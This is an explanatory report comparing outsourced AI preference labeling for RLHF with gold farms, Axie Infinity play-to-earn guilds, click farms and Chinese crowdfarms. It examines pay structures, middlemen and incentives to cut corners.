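# What Play-to-Earn Guilds and Click Farms Predict About Outsourced AI Preference Labeling

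## What is outsourced preference labeling, and why compare it with reward farming?

In outsourced preference labeling, companies that train AI models pay outside firms for human judgments of the models' answers. A preference label records which of two or more answers a person prefers, or how highly the person rates each one. The buyers are labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The sellers, called vendors, have small staffs and recruit contributors, usually independent contractors working from home, to make the labels.

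Reward farming is organized work done to collect a payout attached to an action, whether or not the action serves the payer's purpose. It developed in online games and on social media, well before anyone paid people for their opinions about chatbots. A labeler may do careful and useful work, so labeling is not inherently farming. This report compares the two because of how the work is paid for, which a single task can show.

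### A labeling task

Suppose a tenant pastes a four-page lease into a chatbot and asks whether she can move out six months early without paying the remaining rent. The model produces two answers. Answer A is warm and neatly laid out, and says she owes all six months. Answer B is shorter and drier, but cites a clause on page three that lets her leave on sixty days' notice for a fee of one month's rent. A contributor sees the lease, the question and both answers, chooses B, and writes that B cites the termination clause, while A reads better but would needlessly cost the user five months' rent.

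The lease example is invented, but real tasks are much like it. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, Cox (2026) described hundreds of contractors who work through real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. They read the user's prompt, summarize what they think the user wants, and rate and critique several of ChatGPT's answers. An excellent answer, according to an instruction guide that Cox saw, is helpful, accurate, and "clear, natural and appropriately warm". The contractors therefore have to weigh tone against correctness, as in the lease example. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review.

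### How the choices train a model

One choice does little by itself. A lab collects a great many, over many prompts, and uses them to train a reward model, which predicts which answer people would prefer. The reward model is usually a language model that engineers have altered so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the score. In the standard formulation only the gap between two scores matters:

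P(people prefer B to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of B − score of A))

The predicted chance that people prefer B is 50% if the scores are equal and about 88% if B's score is higher by 2. Training adjusts the reward model so that it assigns higher probability to the choices people made. After training on enough labels, it can score answers that no person has read.

The lab then gives many new prompts to the model it wants to improve. The reward model scores the answers, and training makes the main model more likely to give the kinds of answers that score well. Labs usually add a penalty for straying too far from the starting model, since otherwise the model can learn to produce strange text that happens to score well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

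Contributors influence the final model indirectly, through a prediction of what they would choose. The training data include the choice of B over A and perhaps the written reason, but no evidence of whether the contributor read the lease.

Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) explained that some contributors now also write scoring guides, or rubrics, which labs use to teach and evaluate models. A rubric for the lease question might give three points for finding the termination clause, two for the right notice period and one for a clear layout. A grading model can apply that list to any number of answers, so one rubric can replace many separate choices. Contributors with professional training also write ideal answers for the model to imitate. The published revenue figures combine all of this work, so the share from preference labeling is unknown.

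### From lab to contributor

In a typical order, a lab hires a vendor, which assigns the work to contributors through a platform. The lab writes instructions and specifies how many labels it wants and by when. The vendor recruits and screens contributors, assigns the tasks, checks some of the results and delivers them. The platform is the website where contributors log in, pick up tasks and collect their pay, and it often has a different name from the vendor that owns it. Scale AI, for years the best-known vendor, runs a platform for freelancers called Outlier. It built its earlier workforce on another platform, Remotasks, which had simpler jobs such as outlining cars in photographs. Surge AI owns DataAnnotation and two smaller subsidiaries, which the encyclopedia entry *Surge AI* lists as Get Hybrid and Task Up. Mercor, which began as a hiring service, recruits under its own name and screens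 applicants through video interviews run by AI. Handshake was a job site for college graduates before it moved into AI training.

Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) calls such firms "labor middlemen". The word "middleman" more precisely describes anyone between the vendor and the contributor who takes a share of the pay in return for access, accounts, equipment or supervision. On paper, there is no such person, because the contributor signs up with the platform directly.

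The trade has grown fast. Citing financial documents, The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reported in July 2026 that Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of the year, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run, so a few labs have great influence over Mercor. Handshake started later and grew even faster. The Information reported in April 2026 that its gross annualized revenue from AI training was nearly $1 billion, up from $550 million in January and at most $10 million a year earlier.

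These figures are gross: Mercor counts everything its customers pay, then passes a large part of it on to contributors and keeps a percentage fee (SiliconANGLE, 2025). A Chinese summary of the July documents, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), gives the contributors' share as about two-thirds. On that basis, they received roughly $410 million of the $614 million.

Fewer figures are available for the two older vendors. Sacra's *Surge AI*, an investor-research profile, estimates Surge's 2024 revenue at $1.2 billion, most of it from about a dozen labs. Moreau (2026), in *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI*, gives $1.4 billion for 2025. Surge is private, so both numbers deserve some caution. Scale AI took in $870 million in 2024, according to TBPN Digest's *Bootstrapped Surge AI quietly surpassed Scale AI with $1B+ revenue* (2025). In June 2025 Meta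 bought 49% of Scale for $14.3 billion, and OpenAI, unwilling to share a supplier with a competitor, stopped using it for labeling. Scale has not recovered its old position with the labs. Faisal (2026), in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, reported that in December 2026 Scale laid off dozens of employees from the team that serves the labs, though a spokesperson said the company was still investing in that business.

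The number of people doing the work is harder to establish. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), which announced a funding round that valued Mercor at $20 billion, claims "more than five million experts in our network". Earlier in 2026, Mercor said around 30,000 were working in a given week. The revenue figures suggest that the smaller number is closer to the size of the active workforce. If Mercor had divided $410 million among five million people, each would have received $82 for half a year. Divided among 30,000, it comes to about $525 a week each, a believable average for part-time professional work. Most of the five million have presumably registered but have little or no paid work at any one time.

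Sacra estimates that Surge has about 50,000 expert contractors and 130 full-time employees, or nearly 400 contractors per employee. At that ratio, staff can read only a small fraction of the submissions, so software and other contractors have to do most of the checking.

Advertised pay varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, listed offers of $400 an hour for attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. These rates are the top of the market. *The AI Training Rate Card*, a running count by the job board AITraining.jobs, found 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on December 4, 2026. For roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically offered 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. The gap was widest in law, medicine and finance,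 where Surge offered $300 an hour and a firm called Volga Partners offered $24.

Contributors may also earn less than the advertised rate suggests, because projects stop without warning and they wait unpaid for the next one. *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (Ciraolo, 2026), an Italian investigation, covers a report that accuses Outlier of attracting people with false promises of flexible, well-paid work and then underpaying them.

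### Pay per task and pay per hour

Two common payment methods reward different things. Under a piece rate, the contributor earns a fixed sum for each completed unit. If the lease comparison pays $4, someone who reads all four pages takes twelve minutes per comparison and earns $20 an hour, while someone who skims both answers and picks the one that sounds better takes two minutes and earns $120 an hour. Both submit a choice and a reason to the platform.

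Hourly pay removes that sixfold premium on haste, because the careful reader and the skimmer both earn $20 an hour. But the vendor has promised the lab a volume of labels by a date and now pays for slow work, so it commonly sets a target time or a quota. With a target of eight minutes, the careful reader runs four minutes over on every lease. If the vendor drops people who overrun, she has to read less, or stop the clock and finish unpaid. Either way she in effect earns $2.67 a task, so an hourly rate with a strict target is much closer to a piece rate than it sounds.

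One remaining difference is that a skimmer on a piece rate can use the spare minutes to do more tasks and earn more money, while a skimmer paid by the hour gains nothing by finishing early and has a reason to let the time run. Hourly pay therefore gives vendors a motive to monitor workers' screens. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) described the identity checks and screen monitoring that can come with work on Outlier. The European privacy group noyb filed five complaints about these practices in October 2026. Scale AI rejected the allegations, saying that it discloses what it collects and that contributors agree to it. By early November, regulators had not established any wrongdoing.

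### The principal-agent problem

Both pay schemes face what economists call a principal-agent problem. One party (the principal) pays another (the agent) to do something that takes effort. The principal cannot observe the effort, so it pays for a proxy, something it can observe that normally goes along with effort. This causes problems when the agent can produce the proxy with less effort than the thing the principal wanted.

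With the lease, the lab wants the judgment of a person who has read four pages, but it receives only a letter, A or B, and a sentence or two of explanation. A single label gives the lab very little evidence of how carefully the contributor worked. The lab could pay a second contributor to read the same lease, but that doubles the cost of the label, and even a disagreement would be weak evidence of carelessness because people honestly differ over how far a pleasant tone makes up for a missing detail. Agreement is weak evidence too, since with only two possible answers, a contributor who picks at random will agree with a careful one half the time.

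This problem occurs at least twice in the supply chain. The vendor cannot see how hard a contributor thinks, and the lab cannot see how carefully the vendor recruits and checks contributors, so the lab has to rely on what the vendor delivers and reports. A vendor that takes a percentage of what its customers pay also earns more when it delivers more labels, regardless of how carefully they were made.

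Other payers have long been in this position. The makers of an online game want people to play with interest and keep coming back, but the game can only reward events such as a won match or a killed monster. Players learned to produce those events in bulk for sale, and later play-to-earn guilds lent players the game assets they needed in return for a share of the earnings. An advertiser wants attention from possible customers but can only count actions such as clicks and likes, which click farms sell by the thousand. In both cases, as in preference labeling, someone pays a distant stranger for a small action, and checking that the action means what it should costs a lot compared with the action itself.

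This likeness is the whole case for the comparison, and it is limited. For two decades, researchers and reporters have watched workers and middlemen in games and click farms reorganize around a payout. The record on labeling is short, and strict confidentiality agreements cover much of the work. The farms' history should be informative about labeling if the form of payment shaped them, but less so if the cause was something else, such as very low wages or customers who were content with fake clicks. In that case, a lawyer paid $400 an hour may have little in common with someone tapping through a rack of phones.

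## How did gold farms and play-to-earn guilds organize paid play?

Gold farming is the production of currency, items or high-level characters in an online game for sale to other players. It exists because players with little spare time can pay others who have time but need money. In World of Warcraft, the biggest such game of the 2000s, earning enough virtual gold for good equipment took many hours of repetitive killing and gathering. A gold farmer put in those hours in advance. The buyer paid real money on a website, and the seller's character handed over the gold inside the game.

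Players had traded items for cash since 1987, but the trade became an industry only after 2000 (Heeks, 2008, *Current Analysis and Future Research Agenda on "Gold Farming"*). Korean cybercafé owners turned their cafés into farms, and American traders began hiring players in Mexico and East Asia. China soon dominated the industry, and Heeks guesses that it had 80 to 85% of the workers.

### Inside a gold farm

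Most farms were small, with two to ten computers. Reporters who visited in person usually found two 12-hour shifts a day, seven days a week, with meals and dormitory beds included. Larger farms divided the labor. One owner with 20 staff had three people researching the fastest ways to earn gold and three English speakers doing marketing. The rest farmed in four groups, each led by its best player.

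Gold farm owners tied pay to output, which the game counted for them. Some paid a piece rate, such as 10 yuan ($1.25) for every 100 pieces of World of Warcraft gold. Others set a quota for each shift, such as a million units of the currency in Final Fantasy XI, another online game. In *Knowledge Map of the Virtual Economy*, a report for the World Bank's infoDev program, Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist (2011) found that many farms combined a low basic salary with a performance bonus.

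Nobody has counted the gold farmers. Heeks averaged existing estimates and got about 400,000 workers, earning around $145 a month. Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist instead used player surveys to estimate what buyers spent in 2009 ($3 billion), estimated how much of that went to farmers' wages, and divided by a year's pay. That gave about 100,000 full-time workers, with a range of 71,000 to 203,000 depending on the wage assumed. Their method is easier to check, but it multiplies several rough guesses.

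Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist also ran the first published survey of gold farmers. It reached only 26 people, recruited through an industry contact, and 11 gave a usable figure for hourly earnings. Eight of the 11 made between $0.60 and $1.50 an hour, less than Beijing's part-time minimum wage of $1.70. Six of 16 worked more than 60 hours a week. Heeks found that gold farming generally paid as well as or better than the other jobs its workers could get, and the two findings could both be true if nearby factories and building sites also paid badly.

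### Who kept the money

At least two businesses stood between the worker and the buyer: the farm, and a broker or retailer that found the customers. Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist traced a typical $100 order, in which the payment company took $2, a large Chinese retailer $30, the farm $45 and the worker who had gathered the gold $23. Heeks, drawing on reports from 2005 to 2007, gives the broker a much larger share, about half, with a third for the farm and a sixth for the workers. In one of his cases, the worker got $1.25 for 100 gold, which the farm sold for $3 and the final buyer bought online for $8, so $5 went to sellers further along the chain than the farm.

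The two estimates may differ because the trade changed. By 2010 Chinese retailers had taken over much of the business that American brokers had controlled. Both estimates also depend on a handful of informants, so the difference could be due to chance.

The farm's $45 had to cover rent, food, electricity, computers and game subscriptions. Anyone who could play could also open a farm, and competition kept prices close to costs. Retailing was harder to enter. A retailer needed staff who could write to customers in English, a way to accept foreign payments, and money for advertising, since one click on a search ad for "wow gold" cost $6 to $8. Retailers therefore earned higher profits and paid higher wages than farms. A retailer might have thousands of small farms to call on, and it posted its orders on a buying site where any of them could respond.

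The farms were even easier to replace because a piece of gold is the same however someone obtained it. An industry expert told Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist that farms with human players supplied about 30% of the currency that retailers sold, bots (programs that play automatically) supplied 50%, and hackers who stole from other players supplied the remaining 20%. A bot farm needed perhaps a tenth of the staff of a farm with human players. Some retailers promised gold from "ethical" sources, meaning human players, but customers had no way to check.

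### What the bans changed

Most game companies prohibited the trade and closed accounts they linked to it. Blizzard, the maker of World of Warcraft, closed more than 30,000 in May 2006 alone. One Chinese manager told an interviewer that he had been through five closures and lost thousands of dollars' worth of virtual stock each time.

Heeks describes how gold farms adapted to game companies' restrictions. When Blizzard blocked Chinese internet addresses from its American servers, farms connected through rented computers in the United States and found contacts there to pay the subscriptions. When Blizzard began watching for suspicious gifts between players, sellers disguised the transfers as absurdly high bids for cheap items in the game's auction house. After Jagex blocked lopsided trades altogether in RuneScape in 2007, sellers logged in as the customer to deliver the gold.

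The bans appear to have done little to reduce supply. Between June 2005 and June 2008, the dollar price of the currencies in leading games fell by about 75%. If the bans had removed many sellers, the price should have risen unless demand was falling faster than supply. Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist found that farms treated new accounts as a normal cost of business. Hackers sold stolen accounts as a cheaper substitute.

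Changes to the games did more to curb gold farming. Jagex's redesign of RuneScape removed most of the game's bots, although gold selling survived and ordinary players complained that the game had become worse. Other companies began selling virtual goods directly to players, which took customers away from the farms. Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist considered these direct sales one of the greatest threats to the trade.

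### Axie Infinity and the scholarship

Gold farmers had to break a game's rules to earn money, but play-to-earn games made earning money the main attraction. The most successful was Axie Infinity, made by the Vietnamese studio Sky Mavis. Players collect cartoon creatures called Axies and use them in battles. Each Axie is an NFT, a digital item whose owner is recorded on a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers share).

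A player needs a team of three Axies. Winning battles earns a token called Smooth Love Potion (SLP), which the player can sell on a cryptocurrency exchange or spend on breeding more Axies. Breeding was the main use for SLP, and it was profitable only while people wanted to buy the offspring. The steadiest buyers were newcomers who needed a first team, so existing players' earnings depended on how fast new players arrived. Naavik, a games research firm, warned in November 2021 that the business relied on continued growth and "continued fresh money entering the system".

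Newcomers soon could not afford to join. Vice's *The Metaverse Has Bosses Too. Meet the 'Managers' of Axie Infinity* reported that a starting team cost well over $1,000 when crypto markets were strong. Over half of all players were Filipino, and at the Philippine minimum wage of about $7 a day, a team cost more than 140 days' pay.

Owners with spare Axies began lending them out in arrangements players called scholarships. The borrower, or scholar, played with the owner's team, and the two split the SLP. This was possible because Axie kept a player's login separate from the crypto wallet that held the assets, so a scholar could use the Axies without being able to sell them (Cryptonewz, 2021). But the SLP also went to the owner's wallet, so a dishonest owner could keep all of it, and the scholar could do little about it.

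Players, rather than Sky Mavis, created the scholarship. Sky Mavis co-founder Aleksander Larsen said it opened the game to people who could not afford it. Ali and Vidan (2025), in *Playing, earning, crashing, and grinding*, a case study of the game's rise and crises, put more weight on the owners' interests. They write that as growth leveled off, players created scholarships to keep bringing in the new people their investments depended on. The two explanations are compatible, because owners needed newcomers and most newcomers could not afford to buy in.

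Lending grew from favors among friends into a business. Fortune (2021) described a Filipino scholar named Ramos who bred his own Axies, left his sponsor and lent teams to 15 people, including friends and relatives, for 30% of what they earned. Yield Guild Games, the largest guild, grew from 1,000 scholars in May 2021 to more than 20,000 in March 2022. Li's *Axie Infinity and Yield Guild Games took the Philippines by storm* reported that the Philippines had over 520 guilds by then. Sky Mavis estimated that 60 to 65% of players were scholars.

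### One month's earnings

Yield Guild Games let scholars keep 70% of what they earned. The manager who recruited and trained them took 20%, and the guild took 10%. Elsewhere the owner commonly took 20% to 50%, and Larsen mentioned cuts of up to 75%.

One manager in the Philippines set a quota of 75 SLP a day. A scholar who exactly met it for 30 days would earn 2,250 SLP. The table shows what that amount was worth at 35 cents per SLP in July 2021, 6.6 cents that November and about 2 cents in March 2022.

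| SLP price | Whole month | Scholar (70%) | Manager (20%) | Guild (10%) | Scholar if the owner takes 50% | Scholar if the owner takes 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.35 | $787.50 | $551.25 | $157.50 | $78.75 | $393.75 | $196.88 |
| $0.066 | $148.50 | $103.95 | $29.70 | $14.85 | $74.25 | $37.13 |
| $0.02 | $45.00 | $31.50 | $9.00 | $4.50 | $22.50 | $11.25 |

The bottom row is realistic. In early 2022, the manager with the 75-SLP quota told Vice that his scholars were making $25 to $50 a month. Some players had earned far more during the boom. MEL Magazine gave the example of a scholar who made 200 SLP a day, handed over half and took home about $35 a day.

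The price of SLP affected a scholar's earnings far more than the split did. A scholar who kept a quarter in July 2021 made almost twice as much as one who kept 70% in November. Managers could make up for a falling price by adding scholars, which wasn't possible for a scholar with one account. Vice interviewed a manager who owned over 600 Axies, had about 200 scholars and took in $20,000 a month at the peak.

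A 70% share is also about three times the share the gold farmer got from the $100 order. SLP sold directly on an exchange, so nobody had to pay a retailer to advertise it or answer customers' questions. But many gold farmers had a basic salary, a bed and meals, while a scholar's income depended entirely on a volatile token.

### Recruitment, quotas and second accounts

Demand for scholarships far exceeded supply during the boom. Forkast reported that experienced players who went on Axie's chat servers could expect a flood of requests. Personal connections helped. One young man in the Philippine Daily Inquirer's *Play to Earn* got his scholarship because a friend vouched for him to a manager.

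This gave managers a lot of power. The one with the 75-SLP quota, an American in the Philippines who goes by Rafar, gave new scholars a one-month trial, during which they had to hold a competitive ranking. He also gave them written guides, test matches and live feedback. Other managers set strict quotas and took more than half of the earnings. Dismissing a scholar would have been simple, since the owner held the wallet and the Axies and the scholar had no formal job. Sky Mavis did not regulate these relationships. In June 2021 it publicly condemned managers who were reportedly asking female applicants for nude photographs, but applicants had no employer or labor office to complain to.

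Axie Infinity's energy system limited what one account could earn by stopping most players after about three hours a day, which gave them a reason to open a second account. Vice reported schemes to do this as earnings fell, but did not establish how common they were or how often Sky Mavis caught anyone. Scholarships probably made detection harder. A manager could legitimately control 200 accounts, so owning many accounts was no evidence of cheating, and Sky Mavis would have needed to know whether 200 different people were playing.

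### The collapse

SLP lost value because players produced far more of it than they used. By February 2022, the game was creating four times as much SLP as players were spending on breeding and other features. Slowing growth in the number of daily players was enough to push the price down in the fall of 2021. The number still rose from about 1.45 million to 1.95 million between September and October, but the growth rate had slowed for three months in a row.

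In November 2021 Naavik found that a typical player earned less than the Philippine minimum wage of $7.03 a day. Only high-ranking players still earned more, and their earnings had been falling since August, according to Forkast's *Earnings for Axie Infinity players drop below Philippines minimum wage*. A scholar who earned 75 SLP a day and kept 70% needed a price of about 13 cents per SLP to reach that wage, twice the actual price.

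Naavik compares a few hours of play with a full day's work, which makes scholarships look somewhat worse than they were. If the daily quota took three hours, the 70% scholar still made about $1.16 an hour in November, while the minimum wage came to 88 cents an hour over an eight-hour day. By March 2022 the scholar made 35 cents an hour, less than the minimum wage by the hour as well as by the day.

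Reports of good earnings persisted after the price of SLP had fallen. In January 2022, a 19-year-old student in Cebu told Fortune (2022) that he made $100 to $250 every two weeks after his manager's cut, when the local minimum wage came to about $109. At 2 cents per SLP, he would have needed 357 SLP a day after the cut to make even $100. According to Vice, an exceptionally skilled player could expect at most a little over 324 a day before the cut. The student was probably describing what he had made when prices were higher.

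On February 9, 2022, Sky Mavis abolished SLP rewards in some parts of the game and cut them in others, warning that the alternative was "total and permanent economic collapse". The token's price recovered to almost 4 cents, then fell back to about 2. In late March, hackers stole more than $600 million in cryptocurrency from the network Axie ran on, and Sky Mavis had to suspend withdrawals.

Buyers left first, and monthly trading in Axies dropped from $848 million in August 2021 to under $30 million in March 2022. The price of the cheapest Axies fell by 96%. Many of those who stayed had few alternatives or had already put money into the game. A Venezuelan manager's scholars were still playing for about $20 every two weeks, in a country where the monthly minimum wage had recently been $22. Rafar, who had once made over $1,000 a month from two or three scholars, now made $300 from about 15 and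 planned to add more. Ali and Vidan also found players who talked of continuing to "grind" until they had recovered their investment. In their view, these players saw the risks and looked for ways to manage them, so they were not simply dupes.

### Did the players gain?

*Playing for keeps* (Tan, 2024) uses industry documents and Reddit comments to study Axie players as workers. Tan found volatile earnings, insecure arrangements and onerous conditions, which he traced to the crypto market, to owners rather than players holding the assets, and to Sky Mavis's power to change the rewards by changing the code. The method is good at showing what players complained about, but it cannot show how common those experiences were, and people who post on Reddit may differ from scholars in rural provinces.

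In *NFT Games*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) used blockchain records up to 2023 to study people who traded assets in 12 games. They calculated the profit on each resale as the new price minus the previous one, and concluded that players who traded lost money on average in nine of the games.

Gao and colleagues' table shows a negative mean profit in only five of the nine games, although their text says six. The others were counted because their median or most common result was negative. In Blankos Block Party, for example, resales made $19 on average, but the median resale lost $2.

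Axie, which is not one of the nine, had a mean profit per resale of $197 and a median of $145. But the calculation covers only completed sales, so it leaves out any loss to someone who paid $1,000 for a team in 2021 and never sold it. It also leaves out scholars, who had nothing to sell. The study is therefore better evidence about speculation in these games than about what people earned by playing.

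Defenders of the guilds argue that guilds gave poor people access to work and skills they would not otherwise have had. The case for access is fairly strong. Axie took off in the Philippines during the pandemic lockdowns, when unemployment was at a record high, and the first guilds there started in rural provinces with few jobs. Scholars did not need to risk their savings, and at 2021 prices many earned more than the minimum wage by playing a few hours a day. Gold farmers had faced similar prospects, and most of those one researcher met in China had previously been unemployed or in worse jobs.

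The evidence on training is weaker, and much of it comes from people who ran guilds. Rafar taught his scholars to set up wallets, trade and avoid scams. An interviewee in Witteborn (2025) credited Axie with introducing people to digital wallets and NFTs, but also compared the game to cockfighting. After the crash, a co-founder of Yield Guild Games told Forkast that the guild was teaching its players other skills so they would not depend on scholarships. He said some had become writers, streamers, e-sports players or scholarship managers, but gave no numbers. The new managers' income would still depend on what scholars could earn.

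## How do click farms and crowdsourcing firms organize paid clicks and tasks?

A click farm sells social media followers, likes, comments and views in bulk. Buyers want to look popular to visitors, and they hope the network's software will show their posts to more people. In Southeast Asia, click farms often resemble call centers, with workers tapping on several phones at once. Brazilian click farms are websites that anyone can join from home. A click farm worker can start with a phone and an ordinary Instagram account, whereas an Axie player had to buy or borrow a team of Axies.

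### How an order reaches a worker

In *Plataformas de fazendas de cliques*, Grohmann, Aquino and colleagues (2022) followed four Brazilian click farm platforms from October 2020 to January 2022. They observed the sites, read workers' WhatsApp and Facebook groups, watched YouTube channels about the work, and interviewed workers. These methods can uncover practices that a survey would miss, but they cannot show how common each practice is.

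A client buys a package, such as a certain number of new followers. The platform's software divides the package into single actions and assigns them to workers, who have already registered the accounts they will use. A worker opens a task, follows the client's profile and gets credit once the platform confirms the follow. The rules forbid her to unfollow the client afterward. In the researchers' small sample, most clients were influencers, many of them personal trainers and CrossFit instructors, and a few were politicians, musicians and soccer players.

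One platform paid R$0.01 per action until March 2021, then cut the rate to R$0.006. DigiLabour, Grohmann's research lab, puts the lowest pay at $0.0012 a task, which matches the reduced rate at five reais to the dollar. At that rate, a worker must complete about 833 tasks to earn a dollar. The platform acknowledged that the amount might look small but said each action took only a few seconds. At five seconds per task, earning a dollar would take about 70 minutes without a pause.

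Workers responded to the cut with what they called a "strike of the sites". They organized it in WhatsApp groups, and YouTubers who normally promoted the work publicized it. Some proposed unfollowing every client, so that the clients would lose the followers they had paid for and complain to the platforms.

Most of the workers were women with a history of informal jobs, and some had turned to click farms after they or their husbands lost work in the pandemic. Some spent about 12 hours a day on the tasks, and one said she worked harder than she would have in a formal job. Still, many were grateful for the money. In online threads they listed what they had paid for with it, including diapers, clothes and an electricity bill, and one woman posted a photograph of her full refrigerator.

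### Extra accounts, bots and resellers

An account can follow a profile only once, so a worker needs another account to fill the same order again. A woman told the researchers that without fake profiles "you don't make money". Some workers ran as many as 200 profiles at a time.

Officially, the platforms prohibited fake accounts. One told workers to use only real accounts and threatened to take back any earnings from fake ones. But the platforms also asked people signing up how many accounts they wanted to work with, and published tutorials on avoiding blocks. They needed many accounts to fill their orders, so they had little reason to enforce the rule strictly.

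When Instagram blocks an account, the click farm can no longer confirm the work done through it and does not pay for that work. One worker lost more than R$200 this way, the pay for over 33,000 tasks at the reduced rate. The individual worker bears this loss, whereas in gold farming an account closure could cost the farm's owner thousands of dollars in stock.

Workers therefore keep spare accounts, and many buy them. Sellers advertise in WhatsApp groups, asking about R$0.70 for an empty account and R$1.50 for one with followers and photos. In one exchange, sellers undercut each other from R$1 to R$0.65 in four messages. At R$0.006 a task, a worker earns back the price of a R$1.50 account after 250 tasks, if Instagram does not block it first.

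The same groups sell bots, which can run up to 300 accounts and click automatically. On Facebook, one worker reported making R$2 a day by hand with seven accounts. Another made R$3 with an automatic tool, and a third said that four accounts in four browser windows would bring in about R$10. Some of these people may have had bots to sell, so their figures may be unreliable. But an interviewee said that workers could now make money only with bots. Clients had paid for real followers, but the underpaid workers who were supposed to supply them were using software instead.

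The platforms eventually built their own bots and urged workers to buy them, saying they were more reliable than the ones sold on WhatsApp. A platform could then earn money both from clients who ordered human attention and from workers who bought bots to automate the work.

Other people earned money by training newcomers. Most interviewees had discovered click farms through YouTube channels that promised easy extra income and explained how the tasks worked. Sellers in the WhatsApp groups offered mentoring and bot tutorials. *Click farm platforms* (Grohmann, Aquino and colleagues, 2022), which also covers Colombia, describes YouTubers in a similar role. It connects the resale of accounts, photographs and bots to Latin America's older informal resale markets.

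Click farm workers can easily become dealers themselves. Grohmann, Hidalgo Cordero and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Labor desde Latin America*, include the story of Marcela, a 31-year-old Brazilian who found click farms on YouTube in 2020, when she was unemployed and caring for a child. She borrowed her mother's phone so that she could work on two phones at once. After Instagram blocked several of her accounts, she learned to make fake ones, and then saw in WhatsApp groups that she could sell them to other workers. She now does both jobs, and she didn't need a guild's capital to start selling, only the skill she had been forced to learn when her accounts were blocked. Hers is only one case, but Grohmann, in *Animated videos on click farm*, describes every worker in this market as "a potential reseller".

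Every year since 2019, NATO StratCom COE, a NATO research center, has bought fake engagement for harmless posts and measured how much of it social networks detect and remove. In the sixth round, its report *Social Media Manipulation* found that such services were still widely available. X had improved noticeably, but even there about half of the identified fake accounts and interactions remained.

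### Click work on general microtask sites

Microtask sites let employers post many kinds of small online jobs, including click work. In Brazil, click farming and AI data work belong to the same broader market. *Microwork in Brazil* (Viana Braz, Tubaro and Casilli, 2024) identified more than 50 platforms, some for producing AI training data and others for boosting social media profiles. *Who trains the data for Artificial Intelligence in Brazil?* (Casilli, 2023) put average pay on such platforms at $1.80 an hour and reported that a third of the workers had no other paid job.

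The most detailed count comes from *Bad Job*, for which three researchers at the US Federal Trade Commission, Yeung, Salsburg and Calandrino, checked three English-language microtask sites daily for a month in early 2020. They recorded 2,609 campaigns, each a request for one or more people to do the same task. Of these, 1,526 were meant to influence search results, usually by having people search for a phrase and visit a particular page, and 1,300 asked for social media activity such as likes, shares and follows. Some did both, and about 70% of all campaigns did at least one.

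The social media campaigns offered an average of $0.16 a task, over 100 times the lowest Brazilian rate. But these tasks often required workers to search for the item first, and employers expected each to take about eight minutes. Across all the campaigns, workers completed more than 93,000 tasks during the month and earned roughly $13,200, or about $1.05 an hour by the employers' time estimates.

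Fifty campaigns bought accounts, mostly for email, at an average of $0.80 each. Another 65 asked workers to find particular messages in their inboxes and mark them as "not spam". Email services can use such reports to decide which messages to let through, so these employers were buying false judgments for a system that relies on honest ones. Yeung and colleagues knew of no earlier research that found this kind of work on small microtask sites. They warned that similar abuse could target any system that depends on user activity.

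Their sample may not represent the whole trade. They left out four sites with defenses against automated data collection, and a single employer had posted over 40% of the campaigns on Microworkers, by far the busiest of the three sites they studied. Older research suggests that click work also moves between sites. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a large microtask platform, abusive campaigns fell from 41% of those observed in 2010 to 12% in 2011. On four smaller American sites, researchers put the share at 70 to 95% in 2011. Some of the work may have moved to the smaller sites, but these figures cannot confirm it.

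### Crowdfarms in China

Organizations also form around platforms for legitimate work. On ZBJ, China's largest crowdsourcing platform, clients post jobs ranging from logos to complete business software. Many of the larger jobs go to crowdfarms, small companies that take tasks from a platform and divide them among employees or subcontractors.

*The Dawn of Crowdfarms* reports interviews with 23 people, each from a different firm. Members of the same research group interviewed people at 53 firms for a larger study, *An Examination of the Work Practices of Crowdfarms* (Wang, Papangelis and colleagues, 2021). Both teams recruited participants by posting the interview on ZBJ as a paid task. They interviewed people at firms that were willing to talk, but not those firms' clients or subcontractors.

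Most of the 53 firms had 20 or fewer employees, and all had done business offline before they turned to crowdsourcing. They specialized in software, design or media. Managers usually chose the large jobs, based on the pay and whether their staff could finish on time. They then split each job into parts, assigned these by skill, checked progress and combined the results. Employees gave up control over their hours in return for a monthly wage, health insurance and help from colleagues. Many reported stress and exhaustion, and the firms often relied on overtime.

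Of the 53 firms, 31 sometimes subcontracted part of a large job, typically because they lacked a skill or because the client kept rejecting their work. Some used local business partners. Another 17 usually reposted the part on ZBJ, as if they were ordinary clients, for 70 to 80% of what they were charging. These crowdfarms kept the remaining 20 to 30%, a share no larger than the 30% that Yield Guild Games and its managers together took from a scholar.

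The firms disagreed about whether to tell clients that they subcontracted work. About half of the 23 in the smaller study thought clients had a right to know, while the rest feared disclosure would make them look incompetent and cost them future business. In Wang and colleagues' study, 14 of the 31 firms that subcontracted told the client or asked permission, and 17 concealed it. The firms reported this themselves, so concealment may have been more common. Wang and colleagues recommended that platforms let each client permit or refuse subcontracting and watch for violations.

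Hidden subcontracting does not necessarily mean worse work. Nearly all the firms that subcontracted required regular progress reports, and eight assigned an employee to work directly with the subcontractor. *The Dawn of Crowdfarms* also cites a 2017 experiment by Morris, Bigham and colleagues in which subcontracting by crowdworkers sometimes produced better results. A specialist may do part of a job better than the firm that won it. Clients can also inspect a finished website and withhold payment if it doesn't work, so a crowdfarm has a reason to check subcontracted work before delivering it.

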